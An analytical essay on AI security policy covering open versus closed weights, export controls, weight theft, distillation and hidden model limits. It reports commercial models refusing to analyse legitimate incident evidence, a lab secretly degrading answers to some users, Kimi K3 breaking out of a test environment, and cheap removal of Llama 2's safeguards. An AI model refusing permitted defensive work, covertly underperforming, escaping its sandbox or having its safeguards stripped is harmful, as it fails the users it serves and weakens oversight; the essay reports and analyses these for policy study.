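Removing an open-weight model's safeguards can be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed them from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own purposes.

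Developers can't recall weights once they release them, so misjudging a model's danger has worse consequences when the weights are open. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch can limit further damage if the model is closed, but can only warn people if the weights are open. Tests before release also can't cover the tools and techniques that users will add later.

The harm open weights have caused so far is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson. A company that controlled access to its model could have cut the hackers off once it learned of the attacks, though the attacks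 don't show that the hackers needed an open-weight model.

The permanence of a weight release also benefits honest users, because nobody can withdraw a model they already hold. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried commercial models through APIs, but those models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own equipment and used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. As Commey notes, this is a single case without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how often safeguards on closed models obstruct defenders.

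### Meta's changes of course

Openness was attractive to Meta because the company started out behind OpenAI and Google in AI and earned its money from advertising. In April 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing, so it would benefit if the whole industry adopted and improved Meta's tools.

Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for commercial use, but any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a license. This exception affected only a few giant companies, most of them Meta's competitors. A commercial motive explains both the release and the exception. Security doesn't explain the exception, because it wouldn't restrict a criminal gang or a spy agency, neither of which has products with that many users.

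Zuckerberg set out his full argument in July 2024 in the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama cost Meta less than it would cost a closed lab. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's rules. Customers could adapt the model, keep sensitive data on their own machines and, by Meta's estimate, run its largest version for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

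The letter also made a national security argument. Zuckerberg thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He also thought American universities, start-ups and allies without access to the closed models would fall behind. He argued that openness was an American strength and that labs should work closely with their government to turn it into a lasting lead. He expected large institutions, with their greater computing power, to use open models to check misuse by smaller groups.

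The argument about theft is weaker than it looks, because a thief may fail or succeed only after a delay, whereas publication gives everyone the weights immediately. Labs that guard their weights badly could also improve their security. Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to prefer his conclusion, but he stated that reason in the same letter, which makes it easier for readers to take it into account.

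Meta's dealings with the US military are better evidence of how much security mattered to its original decision. Llama's license prohibited military use. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model, an episode that Özcan and colleagues cite to show how hard such licenses are to enforce. Three days later, Meta announced an exception for American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Meta would hardly have banned military use if it had aimed to supply the American state from the beginning. The exception did serve that aim, because an agency can run an open-weight model on a classified network without connecting to its developer. It also gave Meta a good answer to an embarrassing report. Direct revenue explains little, because the weights were free.

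Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. In July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He gave investors a commercial reason that month, saying that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also gave a security reason, saying that much more powerful AI would bring new safety concerns.

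In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. By then the geopolitical case for American open-weight models was stronger than in 2024, because Chinese companies published many of the best open-weight models and the White House had asked for American alternatives. If that case had determined Meta's choices, Muse Spark would have been open. The profit motive would explain the decision to close it, since a company that has spent heavily to catch up has more to lose by helping its competitors, but so would fear of misuse.

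Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August 2026. It now offers both open and closed models, as OpenAI has done since gpt-oss. A company that releases weights when doing so does little harm to its business would act this way, but so would one that judges the danger of each model separately. Safety tests could help distinguish these motives. If Muse Spark had dangerous abilities that Muse Glimmer lacked, withholding only Muse Spark's weights would be easier to justify on security grounds.

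### Whom withholding delays

Zuckerberg's claim that China would get American models anyway is a claim about how long withholding delays a particular group. Commey's paper, published in 2026, builds a mathematical model of this question. It considers three groups:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if a lab withholds its model.
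- **Opportunistic attackers** mostly use whatever is free and easy to obtain.
- **Defenders** are the many organizations and volunteers who find and repair weaknesses in software.

Two variables, λS and λD, are the yearly rates at which sophisticated attackers and defenders obtain an adequate substitute without a release. They might steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or download a competitor's. Commey assumes that a group's chance of success in the next month is the same however long it has already waited, which makes its average wait 1/λ years. He also discounts later years at a rate ρ, so that early access counts for more. The total discounted time for which a group can expect to have the ability is

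A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

A grows as λ grows, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the ability than defenders if and only if λS is greater than λD. This is the model's main condition, and it holds when the attackers are better than defenders at getting around the restriction.

Commey's illustrative baseline assumes that, without a release, attackers gain access at a rate of 0.95 per year (λS) and defenders at 0.70 (λD), with a discount rate of 0.35 (ρ). Attackers then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, which leaves attackers with 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders with 1.90. Immediate release gives both groups 2.86 discounted years, so defenders gain 0.95 and attackers 0.77.

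The same rates show who would have an equivalent model one year after the lab decides to withhold its own. The last column assumes the ability is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What immediate release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | nearly 100 percentage points |

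In this example, releasing the weights helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release is a good idea depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers would do, how many defenders would use the model, and how much it matters that the developer can't recall the weights.

Different rates can reverse the comparison between the first two groups. If attackers are slow to find a substitute (λS = 0.2) and defenders are quick (λD = 1.5), releasing the weights adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected ability as to defenders'. Attackers may also gain more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense, even when they could have found a substitute sooner than defenders could.

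Commey compares four policies: keeping the model behind an API, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. In the baseline, he assumes that the safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13 percent, although sophisticated attackers can remove them. Giving defenders a head start of about 21 months does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do much better than permanent API access.

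A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before attackers obtain a substitute and before the lab publishes the weights. If defenders complete it at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

[μ / (μ + λS)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)].

A one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time when defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. Making the head start permanent would barely help, because attackers usually find a substitute before defenders finish. In the baseline, where defenders need about five months on average, a one-year head start succeeds 72 percent of the time.

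None of these rates comes from measurements. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a head start in 31 percent, API access in 18 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. The figure for API access fell to 8 percent when he narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32 percent when he widened it. These percentages depend on which assumptions he chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right for a real model.

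In these terms, Zuckerberg argued that λS is high for China. If China already has an equivalent model, withholding an American one takes tools from defenders without weakening China. Withholding it could still be worthwhile to keep the model from opportunistic attackers, whom the espionage argument does not cover.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A 2024 Epoch AI study, cited by Özcan and colleagues, found that open-weight models took 5 to 22 months to match closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch later estimated the lag at about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

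AISI also estimated that, at advertised prices, an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though a weaker model may need more attempts to succeed. The evidence from long simulations comes from only a handful of exercises, and the prices exclude the attacker's labor and the cost of gaining access to a target.

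The lag differs from Commey's substitution time, because a spy might steal a model before an open equivalent appears, while a small hospital might be unable to use the open version for years. Commey treats different groups' waiting times as independent, but the lag affects all of them. A new open-weight release becomes available to everyone on the same day, including opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute on their own.

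The lag therefore sets a rough upper limit on what a lab acting alone can achieve by withholding weights, because a comparable open model ends the defenders' head start even if the lab never publishes. Under Commey's baseline rates, selected defenders have about a 50 percent chance of finishing in time if that model arrives after four months, and 63 percent if it arrives after seven. Defenders need early access to use that time well, which is a reason for staged release rather than keeping a model entirely private.

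The lag may grow again. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, may delay its next flagship from November 2026 to 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. The sources blame new American restrictions and the closed labs' defenses against distillation. However, Z.AI has since released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims performs as well as models three or four times as large.

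### The American dispute of July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but in July 2026 both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Dario Amodei objected that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Supporters of open models accept this but consider it an advantage, because no single company can then decide who uses the model or how.

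Both labs had an obvious commercial interest in withholding weights, because free models compete with the access they sell. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. But openness also has commercial supporters. Start-ups want cheap models to build on, hosting companies earn money by running them, and large customers want to avoid depending on one supplier. Sacks comes from venture capital, an industry that invests in such start-ups.

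Researchers had less money at stake but also needed access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Scientists can modify an open-weight model and study its internal workings, which an API rarely allows.

OpenAI's position was more complicated than Anthropic's because OpenAI had released open-weight models. A spokesperson said that progress in China was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and getting powerful tools to defenders. OpenAI didn't explain how open-weight models would fit into that framework. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

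The dispute is partly about what a restriction could achieve. The US government could forbid American companies to use a Chinese model, and most would obey, but hackers could still download it. In Commey's terms, such a ban would lower λD while leaving λS almost unchanged, a case where restriction favors attackers. Limits on what American labs may publish would be more effective against misuse if American models were well ahead of foreign ones, but the measured lag suggests that this advantage would be brief.

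A rule requiring open and closed models to pass the same tests would be harder to dismiss as self-interest on the part of closed labs than a rule against releasing weights. Closed models might still pass more easily, because their developers can add filters outside the model and watch for misuse. That would favor the closed labs' business, but it would also reflect the greater control they have over how their models are used.

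### China's draft export controls

While Americans debated whether to restrict Chinese models, the Chinese government proposed new limits on exporting AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a license to export. China had used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

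The draft would ban the export of AI tools that write and disguise malicious code, if they meet certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defense systems or core government networks. Tools that find software vulnerabilities would need a license if they met specified benchmarks. This lighter rule makes sense because defenders need such tools to repair their own systems.

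The rules for large models cover their "core technologies", which include weights, source code and architecture. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains, these would need an export license if the model met any one of three tests:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

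The first two tests set high thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with roughly 3 percent of the operations the first requires and has a third of the parameters the second requires. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second test. The third could cover a small, efficient model that the other two miss.

The top-ten test also suggests an aim beyond preventing misuse. A model's rank depends on how good other models are, so a model could leave the top ten without becoming any less dangerous, because ten better ones had appeared. Controls on leading models make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from competitors. The ministry said the proposal did not target any country and was meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to its answers to the press, as copied by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But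 the ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, which fits the competitive aim better.

The draft would treat a restricted model differently depending on how foreigners obtain it:

| How foreigners use the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app, a website or online software | No export control |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export control |
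| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic license available |
| On other servers abroad | Export license |
| By downloading weights as the developer first publishes them | Automatic license available |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export control |

A developer would therefore need an ordinary license to give its weights privately to one foreign customer, but could get automatic permission to publish them for everyone. This difference would make little sense if the government only wanted to keep the technology from foreigners, but it also wants influence abroad. In 2025 it called for international open-source communities and help for developing countries in building AI. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's view that open-source releases support cooperation and shared prosperity. Automatic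 licensing would preserve those benefits and give officials advance notice of companies' releases.

The exemption for APIs also lets Chinese companies earn money abroad while keeping the weights in China, where the developer can monitor use and the government can regulate the developer. A rule like this gives them another reason to adopt the business model of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The public comment period ended on 15 November, and by early December no English-language news outlet had reported that the ministries had adopted the changes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on a legal website on 3 December, still called them a proposal. This is weak evidence that they had not been adopted, because the article describes the comment period as still open, so the law firm may have written it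 earlier.

### How Chinese labs responded

Part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) notes that this requirement covers licensing model weights for use abroad, and that registration is separate from an export license.

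A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration within a week, along with the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorizing their use abroad (quoted in The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026). The account also assured companies that they could carry on selling "as usual". It had an interest in calming them, and registration under temporary rules doesn't guarantee either developer a later license.

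Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. They described this as one of several changes that followed the government's proposal, but that doesn't mean the proposal caused it. The proposal offers automatic licenses for open releases, so it gave Alibaba no clear reason to withhold the weights unless the company feared that the model's abilities fell under the outright ban or that the final rules would be stricter. Alibaba also had a commercial motive, since it sells access to Qwen through its cloud business. It had already withheld the weights of its strongest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, in 2025.

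According to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The models became less useful for attacks but better at finding flaws in software. Developers often make such changes during training, so the companies may have begun before 16 October. They could still have been preparing for the new rules, because the government had been working on them since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies.

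The labs had other reasons to act. AISI had found that Kimi K3 could break out of a test environment and lacked cybersecurity controls, which was bad publicity for a company seeking foreign customers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Z.AI had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about vulnerabilities before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

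A company loses less business by reducing a model's offensive cyber abilities than by keeping the weights private, since few legitimate customers need help attacking other people's computers. It can also still attract developers with an open release. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from the training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk. Somebody who has the weights can train the model on the missing material, though they must first collect it and pay for the computing power.

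## Keeping models from being copied

A company that keeps a model's weights private still has to stop others from copying the model. Commercial and national security interests mostly align here, because a lab doesn't want a competitor to sell a copy of its product and its government doesn't want a rival state to have one. The two interests conflict over how much to spend on protection and which paying customers to turn away.

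One way to copy a model is to steal its weights by breaking into the lab's computers or recruiting an employee. The thief then has the whole model. The other way is distillation, which copies just some of the model's abilities but requires only ordinary accounts.

### Security levels for model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels (SLs). Each level describes the strongest attack that a lab's defenses would probably stop.

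| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
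| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers SL5 is meant to stop can spend a thousand times as much as those SL3 is meant to stop, so a lab that keeps out criminals may still be easy for a determined state to steal from. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers.

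Labs reveal little about which level they have reached. Google wrote in its Gemini 2.5 documentation that it had aligned the model's security with SL2, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anthropic uses its own scale and designed its current level, ASL-3, to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets its weights.

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners. It wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for the two models that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. The admission is believable because it makes Anthropic look worse. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs only in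 its added safeguards, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

A lab can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves its data center. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had done this. The limit works because model weights are far larger than the answers sent to users. If the limit were one megabyte per second, for example, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about a month, which gives the lab time to notice.

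Such limits do little to protect a lab's methods. An employee can explain a valuable training technique in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design their models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who found out from The New York Times more than a year later.

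### Why a lab may spend too little on security

Strong security has drawbacks beyond the price of guards and equipment. Cutting research computers off from the internet slows experiments, and AI Frontiers adds that doing so may put off talented staff who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. A lab that accepts these drawbacks may fall behind one that doesn't.

Much of the damage from a theft would also fall on people outside the lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better security costs a lab $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 15 to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the lab $4 billion in lost business, the security saves it an average of $400 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for the lab. But if a theft would also cost the rest of the country $20 billion, the security saves the lab and the country together an average of $2.4 billion a year, well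 above its price. Similarly, Gan's racing labs move too fast because each counts only its own share of the danger.

The short commercial life of models widens the gap between what a theft costs the lab and the harm it does to national security. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so the theft of a year-old model does little harm to the company's sales. A spy agency could still use that model to find flaws in other countries' computer systems. The agency would not need to sell the model, so the lab might never lose a customer to it or learn of the theft.

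Labs have some commercial reasons to invest in security. Banks and other large customers want suppliers they can trust with their data, and a publicized theft could drive them away. But AI Frontiers warns that companies waiting for such a theft will start too late, because good security takes years to build. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, RAND researchers therefore proposed a national effort to reach SL5. AI Frontiers recommends that the government share what it knows about foreign hackers, and suggests that some lab employees may need security clearances.

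### The value of unreleased models

A thief trying to catch up with the leading lab would gain more from stealing an unreleased model than a released one, because labs test and refine models internally for months before launch. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back a model that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

Testing is a good reason to delay releasing a model, and AI Frontiers suggests that the delay could also give defenders a head start. But about half of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that labs have a commercial reason to let only their own staff use a model that speeds up AI research.

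Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from distilling it, because they cannot use it. But it also makes theft more attractive, because stealing the weights is then the only way to get the model. Outsiders are also less able to judge whether the model is dangerous. AI Frontiers recommends that labs tell the US government about their most capable internal models and how they protect those models.

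### What the American labs allege

Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The larger model, or "teacher", can supply answers to the smaller "student", grade its attempts, or write new practice problems for it.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it published no figures. DeepSeek later wrote in its revised R1 paper that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Such accidental copying is hard to avoid now that so much text on the web comes from AI.

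A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer vision |
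| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic said that it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions.

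In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September it had reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi. Only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved its strongest class of models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

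On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) backed the labs in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations baseless and said distillation was a common practice, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distill Chinese models too.

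DeepSeek expressly lets people train models on R1's outputs, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of theirs to build competing models. The charge of double standards doesn't account for this difference. The ministry's objection that American security agencies were protecting the interests of individual companies is stronger, because the advisory treats violations of a company's terms of use as a matter for the NSA.

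### How much distillation can explain

Estimates of distillation's importance differ widely. CyberScoop quotes the three agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

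No company could build a frontier model from Claude's answers alone, because they contain too little text. If the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 450 times as many.

But a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the third stage of R1's training, so 150,000 exchanges with Claude could matter if they were well chosen. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 10,750 examples in two languages, made from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1.

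DeepSeek tested the effect of distillation using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The version trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, close to R1's own 79.8, and took less computing power to train. DeepSeek concluded, however, that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

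Distillation can therefore help a follower close a gap quickly, but it doesn't explain everything the follower can do. It can't explain how DeepSeek trained V3 with so little computing power, for example. A lab can also distill a model and then improve the result with its own research, so Chinese labs that use distillation won't necessarily stay behind, despite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that they "can never get ahead of us".

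If American labs managed to block distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, the size of the change would show how much Chinese developers had depended on it. But the United States tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026, so outsiders would struggle to separate the effect of those restrictions from the effect of blocking distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because its argument that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models makes export controls look more effective and its own technology harder to match.

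### Breach of contract, theft or threat

People describe distillation in three ways, and the appropriate response depends on the description. If distillation is a breach of a lab's terms of use, it is a private matter. The lab can close the accounts involved or sue, though suing a company in China is difficult.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, Axios reports. Bessent used similar language in July and threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The legal basis for calling distillation theft is uncertain. It is not illegal in itself, and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the answers they receive. Anthropic also alleges that accounts were opened with stolen payment cards, which would be a crime regardless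 of how the answers were used.

Calling distillation a security threat justifies much stronger measures against it. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that authoritarian governments could use them for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. This is plausible, but an independently developed model without safeguards would be just as dangerous. Copying matters to security mainly because it helps a rival state get capable models sooner, perhaps with fewer advanced chips.

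Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on all open-weight models, including those built independently. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the limits. Some have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of training data begins, according to The Straits Times.

### Hiding how a model reasons

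A model's written reasoning is especially useful for distillation because a student model trained on it can learn how to break a problem down, try an approach and correct a mistake, as well as what final answer to give.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the full reasoning for signs of deception or manipulation. For that monitoring, OpenAI wanted to avoid training the model to make its reasoning acceptable to users, and it did not want to show them the unfiltered result. OpenAI did not cite national security. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

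OpenAI charged customers for the hidden reasoning tokens as output. Hiding the reasoning also made it harder for customers to find out why an answer was wrong. OpenAI emailed some users who asked o1 about its reasoning, including a researcher who tested AI models for security flaws, and threatened to cut off their access.

Other developers have tried to get the reasoning that labs hide. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Competition from DeepSeek's R1, which shows its reasoning, also pushed OpenAI to show more of its own models' reasoning.

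### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not offer Claude. It warned that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to improve their own models.

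An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Amodei put the loss at several hundred million in February 2026, during the dispute with the Department of War, when he had good reason to stress Anthropic's patriotism. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either figure. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $5 billion a year when it announced the ban, so a $300 million loss would have been about 6 percent of that.

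The ban is better evidence of a security motive than keeping weights private, because it turns away paying customers. It also has commercial value, since some of those customers belong to groups that develop competing models. But a lab worried only about competition would exclude competitors of any nationality, as Anthropic had done a month earlier when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. The ban also excludes Chinese-owned companies that have no plans to build a language model, such as a carmaker or game studio.

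The ban mostly burdens companies that obey it. Anthropic's own figures show that it didn't stop determined distillers, who went through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on accounts in its programs for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people setting up false accounts had exploited those programs most often.

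### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers, programs that recognize requests on sensitive subjects. If a request seemed to involve hacking, dangerous biology or distillation, the user saw a notice and received an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still answered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling the user.

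Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model received it, adjust the model's internal activity, or add a small set of specially trained weights. It expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the original text quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

The hidden limits applied to people who used Claude for engineering work on another frontier model, whether or not they trained that model on Claude's answers. The safeguards against distillation, which does involve training on those answers, were visible from the start. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* is therefore close but misleading when it describes the hidden limits as aimed at users suspected of replicating Anthropic's technology.

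Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within two days Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 as well.

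Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one because users can probe it to find its limits, and that it therefore blocks more harmless requests. Willison quotes this statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) and argues that Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. But the classifiers screen requests by subject, so they restrict labs regardless of how careful they are, and Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the restriction as partly competitive and calls that motive legitimate. The restriction affected so little traffic that Anthropic gave up almost no revenue, so the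 policy is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

Even an accurate classifier can mostly flag honest users when the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests come from people trying to copy a model. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand will also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly 92 percent of the flagged requests will be honest. Labs can do better by looking for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of nearly identical prompts, but a university team testing a model at scale may produce a similar pattern.

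A researcher who is told that a model's answers were limited can discard those answers or appeal. If the limits are hidden, the researcher could publish a false measurement of what the model can do. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI nevertheless urged labs in a September advisory to move suspected distillers to weaker models, while conceding that legitimate users might suffer. A lab that follows this advice without notifying users will repeat the practice Anthropic apologized for.

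## Government control over who may use new models

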